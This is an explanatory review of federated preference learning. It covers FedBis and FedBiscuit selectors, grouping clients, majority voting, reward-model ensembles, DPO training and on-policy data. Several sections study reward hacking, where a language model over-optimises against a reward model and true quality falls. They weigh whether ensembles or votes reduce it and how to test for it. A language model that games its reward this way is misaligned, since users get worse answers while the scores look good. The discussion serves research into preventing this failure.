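For a weight matrix with $d_{in}$ inputs and $d_{out}$ outputs, the shapes given in *WinFLoRA* (2026) imply an adapter of $r(d_{in}+d_{out})$ numbers at rank $r$. The upload therefore depends on which matrices have adapters, and Wu and colleagues don't specify this. Two common choices are the query and value matrices of the attention layers, or all the large matrices in every layer. At rank 8 and two bytes per number, the published dimensions of the models give these uploads per round:

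| Selector | Query and value only | All large matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-0.5B | 1.1 MB | 8.8 MB |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 8.4 MB | 40 MB |

Yang and colleagues give 76 megabytes for a rank-8 adapter, which matches the bottom right entry at four bytes per number. A small selector needs far less. A client that takes part 47 times with the smallest adapter uploads about 50 megabytes over the whole training and downloads the same amount. It also downloads the frozen model once, which is much larger at about one gigabyte.

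Memory is a bigger obstacle than bandwidth. LoRA reduces the number of weights that change, but the client still has to run the whole model and pass gradients back through it. FederatedScope's sample configuration for a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA uses rank-8 adapters, half-precision numbers and one example at a time. According to its documentation, this might need a graphics card with at least 32 gigabytes of memory. The configuration simulates nine clients that share one copy of the model, so a single client wouldn't need much less. No ordinary phone has that much memory available. For a model with half a billion parameters, the adapter and the optimiser's state add little to the memory needed for the weights, and the memory needed for intermediate results depends on the length of the text. A phone can limit the latter by processing the 32 examples of a batch one by one and adding up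 their gradients.

Training time is harder to estimate. A round of 960 examples with 500 tokens each requires roughly $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations with the smallest selector. A phone that sustains a trillion operations per second would need about 16 minutes. At a tenth of that speed, it would need nearly three hours, presumably overnight and on a charger. Wu and colleagues ran their experiments on machines with an Nvidia A100, a data-centre card, and report no measurements on phones. Devices could also use different ranks to suit their computing budgets, as in FlexLoRA, but a lower rank saves little memory as long as the full model has to be loaded.

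Users also have to supply enough labels. A user who chooses between two answers once a day would need more than eight months to label 260 pairs, the number held by the smallest client in the question-answering benchmark. Most users would have far fewer. If the server weights clients by the amount of data they have, a client with one pair hardly affects the selector, but if it weights them equally, that client supplies a fifth of the average in every summarization round it joins, after training for 30 steps on the same pair. The server could let small clients take fewer steps or require a minimum number of pairs. A minimum would leave out the people who use the assistant least, and their preferences may differ from those of heavy users.

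## Grouping clients and training several selectors

FedBis trains one selector for everybody, and how well it serves a client depends on how many others share that client's taste. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* shows how uneven the result can be. It simulates 40 clients who disagree about whether answers should be elementary or at PhD level and whether they should be humorous. These preferences divide the clients into four groups, with 15 clients in each of the two elementary groups and five in each of the two PhD-level groups. All 40 clients trained one reward model by federated averaging.

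After 200 rounds, the model's choices matched the clients' preferences on 62% of test pairs on average. The figure was about 98% for clients who like elementary, humorous answers. For those who like serious, PhD-level answers, it was only about 10%, so reversing the model's choices would have served them much better.

Ozdaglar (2024) criticizes most RLHF for assuming that people's preferences are similar enough for a single reward model, and proposes clustering as one way to learn several. FedBiscuit applies the same idea to selectors trained on private data. The server groups clients by how well each selector predicts their choices.

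### The objective and the constraint

FedBiscuit trains $U$ selectors, $\phi_1$ to $\phi_U$, where $U$ is odd so that their votes can't tie. Each client counts only its loss under the selector that suits it best:

$$\min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_U}\ \sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m\,\min_{u}F_m(\phi_u)$$

If clients split 70/30 on every pair, the best single selector has an average loss of 0.61, but two selectors, one for each side, could bring the loss close to zero.

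FedBiscuit alternates between grouping clients and training selectors, because the best choice of each depends on the other. The server groups the clients while the selectors stay fixed, and then the clients train the selectors while the groups stay fixed.

Wu and colleagues add a constraint on the sets of clients $M_u$ that use each selector:

$$\max_u|M_u|-\min_u|M_u|\le 1$$

With three selectors, the 53 clients of the summarization benchmark must form groups of 18, 18 and 17. This constraint balances the number of clients per group but not the amount of data. An average group has about 31,000 preference pairs, and the largest client alone holds 42% of that number.

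The constraint also conflicts with the objective. When a client's best selector already has its maximum number of clients, the client trains a different one, but the objective still counts the client's loss under its best selector. FedBiscuit instead reduces each client's loss under the selector the server assigned to it.

### Warm-up

All the selectors start as copies of the same pretrained model, so each client's loss is initially the same on all of them and the server has no basis for sorting clients. FedBiscuit therefore begins with a warm-up phase, in which the server trains the selectors one after another with the FedBis procedure, for 50 rounds each. The server randomly draws different clients for each selector, which makes the selectors diverge.

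The warmed-up selectors probably differ only slightly. In the summarization benchmark, with five clients per round, a client has a 99% chance of helping to train any given selector during that selector's 50 rounds. All three selectors therefore learn from almost the same clients, though in a different order and with different frequency.

Small accidental differences between selectors can be enough to separate clients with different preferences. For example, clients might disagree only about whether the shorter answer is better, and after warm-up the three selectors might give the shorter answer probabilities of 55%, 52% and 49%. Clients who like short answers have their lowest loss on the first selector, and clients who like long ones have theirs on the third. Further training will widen the difference between these two selectors. However, no client picks the second selector, so it would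 get no further training if clients could choose freely.

When clients disagree on several matters, chance also influences which disagreement the groups reflect. If the warmed-up selectors happen to differ on humour but not on length, the first grouping will separate clients by their preference for humour.

### Regrouping

Before training starts, each client sets aside a small part of its preference pairs as a validation set. Every $\tau$ rounds, the server sends all the selectors to all the clients, including those it hasn't drawn for training. Each client computes each selector's average loss on its validation set and reports these $U$ losses to the server. This gives the server some information about the client's preferences.

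The server first assigns each client to the selector with its lowest loss. It then takes the largest group, keeps as many clients as the group has room for, and moves the others to selectors on which their loss is higher. It repeats this until the groups are even. Here is an example with six clients, three selectors and room for two clients per selector:

| Client | Loss on 1 | Loss on 2 | Loss on 3 | First choice | After balancing |
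|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 1 | 2 |
| d | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 1 | 3 |
| e | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 2 | 2 |
| f | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 3 | 3 |

Clients a to d all choose selector 1, which has room for only two of them. If the two with the lowest losses stay, c moves to selector 2 and d to selector 3, their second choices. Each selector then has two clients, and the average loss rises only from 0.457 to 0.462.

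Wu and colleagues don't state which clients stay when a group is full, and the choice can greatly affect the average loss. If the server kept c and d instead, a and b would both move to selector 2, which would then have three clients and also need balancing. If a had to leave again, it would end up with selector 3, the worst one for it, and the average loss would be 0.52.

Keeping the clients with the lowest losses isn't always right either. A client whose choices are erratic has a high loss on every selector, so this rule would tend to move it even if its second-best selector suited it much worse than its best. Choosing the assignment with the lowest total loss would be better. This is a standard optimisation problem that a server could solve quickly for 53 clients and three selectors.

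A small validation set also makes the reported losses noisy. Suppose a client has 50 validation pairs, and the difference between its losses on two selectors has a standard deviation of 0.2 across pairs. The average difference then has a standard error of about 0.03, which is larger than the gaps of 0.02 and 0.01 that determined the groups for clients c and d. Such clients may switch groups at every regrouping because of noise alone, though a wrong assignment does them little harm when two selectors suit them almost equally well. It is less clear what happens to the client with a single preference pair, which can't use that pair both for training and as an independent test.

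### How far a selector moves in a round

Between regroupings, training works much as in FedBis. The server draws $A$ clients from the whole population and sends each one only its group's selector. Let $\mathcal{A}_u$ be the sampled clients that belong to group $u$. After they return their trained copies, the server computes

$$\phi_{u,r+1}=\Big(1-\sum_{m\in\mathcal{A}_u}p_m\Big)\phi_{u,r}+\sum_{m\in\mathcal{A}_u}p_m\,\phi^m_{u,r,K}$$

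Wu and colleagues replaced the FedBis rule because the number of clients per selector now changes from round to round. When the server draws five of 53 clients and there are three groups, a given selector gets no clients in about 12% of rounds. With five groups, this happens in nearly a third of rounds. In those rounds, the FedBis rule would add up an empty list and set the whole adapter to zero, whereas the new rule leaves the selector unchanged.

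As printed, though, the new rule takes small steps, and they shrink further when the sampled clients are split among several groups. If all clients have equal weight ($p_m=1/53$) and two of the sampled clients belong to the same group, that group's selector moves only $2/53$, or 3.8%, of the way to the average of the copies those two clients return.

In the summarization task, a selector moves on average 3.1% of the way to the mean of the returned copies each round. Over the 350 rounds after warm-up, that adds up to about 11 full steps, where a full step goes all the way to the mean. In the question-answering task, the rounds after warm-up add up to only about six full steps. If the server averages with equal weights during warm-up, each selector takes 50 full steps in that phase. So if the program follows the printed rule, most of each selector's training happens before the server has grouped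 any clients.

If the server normalised the weights within each group, a selector would take a full step in every round in which its group takes part, but in some rounds it would become the copy returned by a single client. If the server used a global learning rate instead, the rate would have to be about 32 for a selector to take one full step per round on average in the summarization task.

### What the extra selectors cost

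The selectors take little storage because they share one frozen base model and differ only in their LoRA adapters. The main overhead is communication, because every regrouping sends every adapter to every client. Wu and colleagues regroup every 50 rounds for summaries and every 100 for question answering, starting right after warm-up. The table counts adapter downloads over all 500 rounds and assumes the intervals stay the same with five selectors.

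| Task and number of selectors | Warm-up rounds | Regroupings | Downloads for regrouping | Downloads for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 3 | 150 | 7 | 1,113 | 2,500 |
| Summaries, 5 | 250 | 5 | 1,325 | 2,500 |
| Questions, 3 | 150 | 4 | 2,400 | 5,000 |
| Questions, 5 | 250 | 3 | 3,000 | 5,000 |

With three selectors, regrouping increases the number of downloads by a little under half. A client in the summarization task downloads 21 extra adapters, or about 185 megabytes for the smallest selector with adapters on all its large matrices. Uploads hardly increase, because a client sends back only a few numbers.

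These figures would be very different for a phone company with a million users. Training with ten clients per round sends 5,000 adapters in 500 rounds regardless of the number of users, but four regroupings with three selectors would send 12 million. All those phones would also have to be online and run the selectors on their validation pairs. The server could instead have only the clients drawn for each training round compare selectors, which would reduce the total to 15,000 downloads. But it would then have losses for only a few clients at a time, so it couldn't balance the groups across the whole population as FedBiscuit does.

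The selectors also have to split a fixed amount of training, 500 rounds including warm-up. With three selectors, each gets a third of the client training that FedBis gives its only selector. With five, each gets a fifth, and half the rounds are over before the server first groups the clients. A FedBiscuit selector can therefore be worse than the FedBis selector even if the server finds the right groups.

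### Is it right to force equal groups?

FedBiscuit builds on earlier clustered federated learning methods, including IFCA (Ghosh et al., 2020) and a method by Sattler et al. (2020). According to *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling*, the server in this approach trains several models, and each client joins the one that fits its data best. These methods don't force groups to be equal in size, so a model that no client joins gets no training.

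Unbalanced client groups are a particular problem when the selectors vote. Including an untrained selector would add a vote that has little to do with anyone's preferences. Wu and colleagues argue that leaving it out would make reward hacking easier, because the language model would have fewer selectors to satisfy. They also expect a selector with very few clients to overfit to those clients. Balancing the groups avoids these problems and bases each vote on roughly the same number of clients.

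The constraint puts some clients in the wrong group whenever the real groups differ in size. Suppose that 45 of the 53 clients prefer short answers and eight prefer long ones. Even in the best case, where two groups of 18 contain only clients who prefer short answers, the third group combines the eight who prefer long answers with nine who don't. The eight are outvoted in their own group, so no selector represents them. Without the constraint, they could have had a selector to themselves.

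Forcing the groups to be equal in size can leave a minority without a selector if it is smaller than half a group. With three selectors, that means less than a sixth of all clients, and with five, less than a tenth. Using more selectors therefore protects smaller minorities, but each selector gets less training.

The server could also give groups of different sizes equal training. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling* proposes FedGD, which lets each client join the model with the lowest validation loss and then samples equally from each group. Each client in a group of five therefore trains three times as often as a client in a group of 15. In the simulation with groups of 15, 15, five and five clients, FedGD recovered all four groups exactly. When the researchers allowed only two groups, it separated elementary from PhD-level clients but left humorous and serious ones mixed. The researchers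 had GPT-4o-mini write the answers in clearly different styles, however, and real preferences may not fall into groups at all.

The same researchers also tested FedBiscuit's grouping with reward models and four groups. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each client's assigned model agreed with that client after 400 rounds, before any further training on the client's own data. The last column is for 34 real annotators of summaries, whose true groups are unknown.

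| Training | Equal groups | Unequal groups | Real annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 50.4 | 55.6 | 60.8 |
| FedBiscuit | 68.8 | 78.5 | 59.1 |
| One model per true group, trained centrally | 92.1 | 92.3 | – |

Grouping helps a lot when clients contradict each other, but it falls well short of what the true groups would allow. The server probably had trouble finding those groups, though the results come from a single run. Forcing the groups to be balanced in size can't be the main reason, because that does no harm when the true groups are equal, and FedBiscuit did worse there than with unequal groups. The description of the FedBiscuit runs also mentions reassignment by lowest validation loss but no balancing.

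On data from the real annotators, FedBiscuit did no better than one shared model. Wu and colleagues note that these annotators met occasionally to reach a consensus, so they may have disagreed little. Even in the simulations, the shared model does better after further training on each client's own data. This matters for personal models, but FedBiscuit's selectors label the server's answers without that further training.

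## Combining the choices of several selectors

After training, FedBiscuit's server has several selectors but needs one label for each pair of answers. It runs every selector on the pair and takes a majority vote, so if two of three selectors choose A, the label is A. The number of selectors is odd because an even number could tie. A vote for A counts the same whether the selector gives A a probability of 51% or 99%.

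Wu and colleagues want the vote to represent groups of clients who disagree, and also to make reward hacking harder by correcting the mistakes of individual selectors. A dissenting selector is probably wrong if the vote is there to correct mistakes, but it may be right about its own clients if the groups really disagree. The server can't tell which is the case because it sees only the votes.

### A majority of groups may be a minority of clients

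Wu and colleagues write that most clients favour the winning answer, but this doesn't follow. Suppose nine clients form three groups, and each selector learns its group's majority choice:

| Group | Clients who prefer A | Clients who prefer B | Selector's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | A |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | B |
| Total | 4 | 5 | A wins 2 to 1 |

A wins with the support of four of nine clients. A single FedBis selector trained on the same clients with equal weights would give A a probability of 44% and choose B, so the simpler method satisfies more clients here. An answer can win with just over a third of the clients when there are three equal groups, and with just over 30% when there are five. In the summarization benchmark, whose groups have 18, 18 and 17 clients, 19 of the 53 clients could be enough.

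Grouping clients by preference makes such results less likely, because clients in the same group tend to agree. But the server groups them by their average loss over many pairs, so clients in a group can agree about length and still disagree about humour.

The server could average the selectors' probabilities instead of counting votes. In the example, the probabilities for A are 67%, 67% and 0%, which average 44%, so B wins. This result matches the preference of most clients if the groups are equal in size and each probability matches the share of clients in that group who prefer A. However, averaging also gives the same label as a single well-trained selector, which removes much of the reason for having groups.

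Neither rule helps a lasting minority. Suppose two groups like short answers, the third likes long ones, and all three preferences are about equally strong. The third group's selector loses every vote on length, so the labels on those pairs are the same as if its clients had never taken part. Its vote matters only when the other two selectors disagree, perhaps about humour.

### How many mistakes a vote can correct

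If three selectors are each right with probability $p$ and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p)$$

If three selectors are each right 60% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. With five such selectors, the vote is right 68.3% of the time. If the selectors always make the same mistakes, the vote is right 60% of the time no matter how many there are. Voting can also reduce accuracy. If three independent selectors are each right 40% of the time on a certain kind of answer, their majority vote is right 35.2% of the time.

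FedBiscuit's selectors probably share many mistakes because they start with the weaknesses of the same frozen base model, are given the same instruction about what to prefer, and train on data from almost the same clients during warm-up.

In the July 2024 version of Wu and colleagues' paper, the single FedBis selector agreed with human choices on 70.4% of test pairs, and FedBiscuit's three selectors together agreed on 70.5%. Three selectors as accurate as the FedBis one would have reached 79% if their mistakes were independent. FedBiscuit's selectors may make many of the same mistakes, or each may be less accurate than the FedBis one, since three independent selectors with an accuracy of 64% would also produce this result. Noisy test labels may contribute too, because if an annotator chose carelessly, good selectors will all be marked wrong. Wu and colleagues don't report each selector's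 accuracy or how often the selectors disagree, which would help to separate these explanations.

### Ensembles of reward models

The idea that several selectors can resist reward hacking comes from work on reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. A much larger reward model took the place of human judgement. It labelled the training pairs and later scored the results, so the researchers could see when optimisation raised the small models' scores but lowered the "true" one. They compared three ways to combine the five scores:

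- the mean
- the lowest score
- the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, measured by the variance

In one test, the ensemble picked the best of up to 12,500 answers after training on data in which a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. Using the mean still led to over-optimisation, but the two cautious rules prevented it. Ensembles improved the final true score by up to about 75% over single reward models. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

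In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and fine-tuned each into five reward models per task. The reward models were about equally accurate on data similar to their training data, but two from different pretraining runs disagreed about the best of 16 answers more than half the time. Models from the same run shared more errors and overrated the answers that one of them had picked.

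Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat single reward models. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because all the reward models in the ensemble made similar errors. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats, and summarizers trained for quality became too wordy.

FedBiscuit's selectors share their pretraining, so they resemble the weaker kind of ensemble. Training them on different groups of clients may make them more diverse, but it also gives each selector less data. Coste and colleagues gave every reward model all the data because models trained on less of it performed worse.

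Voting has one advantage over taking the mean. A single faulty reward model can raise a bad answer's mean score by rating it extremely high, whereas a faulty selector has only one vote. With an odd number of selectors, the majority picks the answer favored by the median difference between the two answers' scores, and the median is one of the rules that Eisenstein and colleagues tested. Voting still fails when most of the selectors share the fault.

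*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested a design closer to FedBiscuit's, in which one reward model has three output layers, or heads, on a shared body. When the language model trained against an ordinary reward model, the true score rose and then fell. The paper reports that the three-headed version largely solved this problem. It used only three heads because earlier work had found no gain from four or five ensemble members with a fixed amount of computation. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) still describes the lowest score and the variance penalty as the more effective ways to combine reward models, but FedBiscuit's votes use neither. In Wu and colleagues' comparison of small selectors, win rates fell as the number of selectors rose from one to three to five.

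### Did FedBiscuit reduce reward hacking?

The July 2024 version contains a curve that Wu and colleagues interpret as reward hacking. The ICLR version repeats the claim that FedBiscuit protects against reward hacking but shows no such curve.

A fixed language model wrote several summaries of each post, and a selector picked the best one. Auto-J, a language model that rates answers, scored the picks made at different points in the selector's training. The ratings rose and later fell with both FedBis and centralised training, but with FedBiscuit they were still rising when training ended after 500 rounds.

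But in this test the selector changed while the language model stayed the same, so the decline looks more like overfitting to the training pairs than reward hacking. A test of reward hacking would keep the selector fixed, train the language model against it for progressively longer, and check whether an independent judge's ratings fell as the selector's approval rose.

The comparison also favours FedBiscuit because each of its three selectors ends with only about as much client training as the FedBis selector had after 167 rounds. FedBiscuit's ratings might have fallen too with more training. Running it for 1,500 rounds would show whether voting prevents the decline or the selectors just reach it later.

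### Averages, extremes and adaptive weights

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compares ways to combine rewards from groups that disagree. Its clients are countries in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys, which contain 2,554 multiple-choice questions. Each client has a small model that predicts how people in that country would answer. The server's two-billion-parameter language model predicts the popularity of each answer option, and each client returns a reward for how well the prediction fits its country. The server combines these rewards into one and uses it for reinforcement learning.

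Taking the average treats all countries alike. Taking the minimum optimises for the country that the model serves worst, and taking the maximum for the one it serves best. The researchers' own adaptive rule gives more weight to countries with low past scores. With $h_g$ as the past score of country $g$, $r_g$ as its current reward and $N$ as the number of countries, the combined reward is

$$\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_g e^{\alpha_g r_g}\Big),\qquad \alpha_g=\frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_{g'}e^{(1-h_{g'})/0.1}}$$

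Two countries with past scores of 0.9 and 0.7 get weights $\alpha_g$ of 0.12 and 0.88. The server uses this formula only when a fairness index is below 0.9, and otherwise takes the ordinary average. For each question, the index is $1/(1+(s/m)^2)$, where $m$ is the mean reward across countries and $s$ is its standard deviation. Rewards of 0.9 and 0.3 give an index of 0.80. Two rewards of 0.1 give the maximum index of 1, so a model that performs equally badly for every country counts as fair.

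The table shows results for ranking the answer options. The score runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for correct positions near the top. The language model was trained on the same score.

| Rule | Fairness index | Average score | Worst country's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
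| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

The adaptive rule had the highest average score and fairness index, but plain averaging did slightly better for the worst-served country. The paper's text gives the adaptive rule's worst-country score as 0.61, but the paper's table lists that figure as the average score. The minimum rule is meant to protect the worst-served country, yet it gave that country the lowest score of the four rules. These differences are small, and Srewa and colleagues give no margins of error. When the model predicted percentages instead of rankings, the two measures they recommend gave fairness indices of about 0.99 under almost every rule. With indices that high, the adaptive rule falls back on the average, so it can't improve much on plain averaging.

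Most of these rules don't work with plain A or B votes, because they need a number for each answer. If a vote for an answer counts as 1 and a vote against it as 0, both answers have a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1 whenever the selectors disagree, so the minimum and maximum rules produce a tie on every split vote. Averaging the votes gives the same winner as the majority. A server could give some selectors more weight in the vote, which would keep the idea behind the adaptive rule but not its formula.

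The selectors' probabilities could replace the missing scores. In the example with nine clients, the lowest probability is 0% for A and 33% for B, so the minimum rule would choose B. But under this rule, one overconfident selector could decide the result.

Only the differences between a reward model's scores matter, so two models can use very different scales. If one model scores two answers 5 and 4 and another scores them −1 and 0, the minimum always comes from the second model. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a training penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. A selector doesn't need this correction, because it only outputs how far one answer leads the other.

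### Choosing a reward model for each answer

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Replacing Parameters with Preferences*, train a router to decide which client's reward model to use. They work with models that answer questions about images. Each of three clients trains a reward model on its own kind of data: medical images, images with text, or detailed descriptions. Each client uploads its reward model to the server and downloads the full set. The clients then use federated averaging to train the router to weight the reward models in a way that predicts the clients' preferences. During reinforcement learning, the router picks one reward model for each answer.

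A language model scored the results. The table gives the average scores, first for clients whose reward models differ in design and size, then for clients whose reward models have the same design.

| Reward models | Method | Medical | Text in images | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Average of scores | 7.40 | 8.76 | 4.97 |
| Different | Random choice | 6.28 | 7.52 | 7.60 |
| Different | Router | 8.25 | 8.73 | 7.73 |
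| Same | One model by federated averaging | 8.25 | 9.05 | 8.08 |
| Same | Srewa and colleagues' rule | 8.32 | 8.77 | 8.25 |
| Same | Router | 8.58 | 9.06 | 8.15 |

The router helps most when one reward model is poor. The weakest model alone scored only 3.44 on descriptions, and including it in the average lowered the result to 4.97. Even choosing at random avoided most of that drop. When all the reward models have the same design, the router's advantage over a single federated model is clear only on medical images. Lu and colleagues claim the highest average score in all three areas, but Srewa and colleagues' rule did better on descriptions.

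A router could also work with binary selectors, but it would have to choose one selector for each pair of answers and use that selector's vote. Lu and colleagues' router chooses a reward model for each answer separately, so two answers to the same question can get their scores from different reward models, which may not use the same scale.

Downloading every client's reward model is feasible for three hospitals but not for a million phones. Routing also addresses a different kind of disagreement from the one FedBiscuit was designed for. The router's input includes the question and the answer, but not who is asking. It can learn to use the medical client's reward model for medical questions, but it treats two users the same way even if they want opposite answers to the same question.

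## Using a selector to steer the language model

Once selector training ends, the server no longer needs the clients. It uses prompts it already holds, the language model to be improved, and either the single FedBis selector or the vote of the FedBiscuit selectors.

### From prompts to labelled pairs

In Wu and colleagues' summarization task, the server holds 42,782 Reddit posts without preference labels. It handles each post in four steps:

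1. The language model writes $n$ summaries of up to 80 tokens each, at a temperature of 0.7.
2. The server forms every possible pair of summaries, $n(n-1)/2$ in all.
3. The selector reads the post with both summaries and outputs A or B.
4. The server stores the pair with that letter as its label.

The temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At 0 it always takes the most likely token, so all $n$ summaries would be identical. At 0.7 the summaries differ, though the model still favors likely tokens more than it would at 1. Question answering works the same way, with up to 300 tokens per answer. The prompts come from Reddit or from SafeRLHF, a collection made for safety research.

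The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of answers:

| Answers per post | Pairs per post | Answers to write | Selector runs, one order | Selector runs, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 85,564 | 42,782 | 85,564 |
| 4 | 6 | 171,128 | 256,692 | 513,384 |

The extra pairs may not help much. When Wu and colleagues went from two to four answers per Reddit question, the win rate rose in three of six comparisons and fell in the other three. If the selector ranks four answers consistently, its six labels contain no more information than that ranking. A server could also keep just one pair per prompt, the answer with the most wins and the one with the fewest.

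### The DPO loss on one pair

The server then trains the language model on the labelled pairs with DPO, in batches of 32. One pass over 42,782 pairs takes 1,337 steps. Wu and colleagues report three passes in their text but five in their tables of settings.

DPO has the same goal as RLHF, which is to raise the reward $r$ while paying a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If $\beta$ is the strength of that penalty, the model that best balances the two gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ the probability

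$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{0}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_0)+\beta\log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it disappears from the difference between their rewards. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry model gives the loss:

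$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

In this formula, $y_w$ is the answer the selector chose, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a long answer has a large negative log-probability.

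Suppose the language model has written a short and a long answer to the question about the wine stain, and the selector chose the short one. The log-probabilities might be:

| Answer | Starting model | Model in training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (chosen) | −40 | −36 | +4 |
| Long | −200 | −205 | −5 |

With $\beta=0.1$, the expression in brackets, called the margin, is $0.1\times(4+5)=0.9$, and the loss is 0.34. Before training, both changes were zero and the loss was 0.69. If the selector had chosen the long answer, the loss would now be 1.24, and training would push the model back. The long answer's much lower probability doesn't affect the loss, which depends only on changes from the starting model.

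The loss would also be 0.34 if the short answer had fallen to −42 and the long one to −211. DPO can therefore make the chosen answer less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. The lost probability goes to answers that the selector never compared.

A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point. A margin of 0.9 requires a difference of 1.8 between the two changes when $\beta$ is 0.5, and a difference of 9 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Wu and colleagues don't report the $\beta$ they used.

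### Asking in both orders

The server shows each pair to the selector in only one order, so position bias ends up in the training labels. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) prompts language models to compare answers in both orders. It keeps a preference if both orders agree and otherwise chooses at random, because the tournament needs a winner. A server that only collects training pairs can instead drop those where the two orders disagree.

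How much this filtering helps depends on the kind of errors the selector makes. Suppose it is 80% accurate. If it chooses by position on 40% of pairs and is right on the rest, filtering leaves 60% of the pairs, all correctly labeled. If it is instead wrong in both orders on 20% of pairs and right on the rest, filtering removes nothing.

The second look doubles the number of selector runs, but this takes little extra computation if the selector is small. For a 400-token post with two 50-token summaries, a second run of a selector with half a billion parameters adds about 7% to the arithmetic operations needed to write the summaries with a seven-billion-parameter model, by a rough count. With four summaries, and therefore six pairs, the second runs add about 36%.

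Losing data can matter more. In Guan and Du's measurements, GPT-5-mini chose the first of two GPT-5.2 answers only 32% to 36% of the time. A judge that picks the first answer 35% of the time across both orders must contradict itself on at least 30% of pairs. Those are probably the closest pairs, so discarding them leaves mostly pairs with obvious differences. Averaging the two orders, as described earlier for the wine-stain pair, keeps all the data.

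### Does a model learn more from its own answers?

The federated alternative to a selector is to train the language model directly on the clients' pairs with DPO. Wu and colleagues found that this worked less well. They think a plausible reason is that other people or models wrote the clients' answers, so the language model learns which of two unfamiliar answers is better but not how to improve its own. The server's artificial pairs, by contrast, consist of the model's own answers.

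The DPO loss makes this plausible. If a Reddit user's answer has a log-probability of −300 and training raises it to −290, the model will still almost never write it. Training helps only if the change carries over to answers the model does write. But the comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because the two methods also differ in their prompts, the number of pairs and where training happens.

Researchers call a model's own answers "on-policy" and everyone else's "off-policy". Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, compared the two with the same labeller for both. It was PairRM, the pairwise model with 0.4 billion parameters, which does the job of a selector here. They trained three language models for one or two rounds and measured the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, with a correction for answer length:

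| Answers in the training pairs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Others' | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Others', then others' | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Others', then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | about 19 | 5.6 |

Llama 3 learned more from its own answers in both rounds. Zephyr did best when it trained first on others' answers and then on its own, while Phi-2 got worse after one round of training on its own answers. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model first needs varied answers to learn what people prefer, and then benefits from high-quality ones.

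*SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) found that the effect of training a model on its own answers also depends on the type of task. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own answers rather than others' raised its win rate by 5.7 points in mathematics and 7.0 in coding, but lowered it by 2.9 points in creative writing and 3.3 in personal recommendations. Overall, the two sources performed about equally, and an even mixture beat both with the same number of pairs.

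This evidence supports Wu and colleagues' explanation more strongly for language models that already answer well than for the ones they used. Gemma-2B and LLaMA-2-7B had been instruction-trained only on the Alpaca dataset, which makes them more like Zephyr than Llama 3. Wu and colleagues' tasks were also closer to recommendations than to mathematics. However, the off-policy answers in these experiments came from other language models, and may be better training data than Reddit comments.

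A selector can label answers from any source, so the server could combine the language model's own answers with some from a stronger model. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports that a basic Mistral model did better when trained on pairs written by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than on its own pairs, although models with more instruction training did better with their own.

In a real deployment, the clients' pairs might be on-policy. Wu and colleagues imagine a phone assistant that writes both answers and a user who picks one. If the assistant is a copy of the language model that the server wants to improve, training directly on the clients' pairs would also have the advantage of on-policy data.

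### Unfamiliar prompts, old labels and wrong labels

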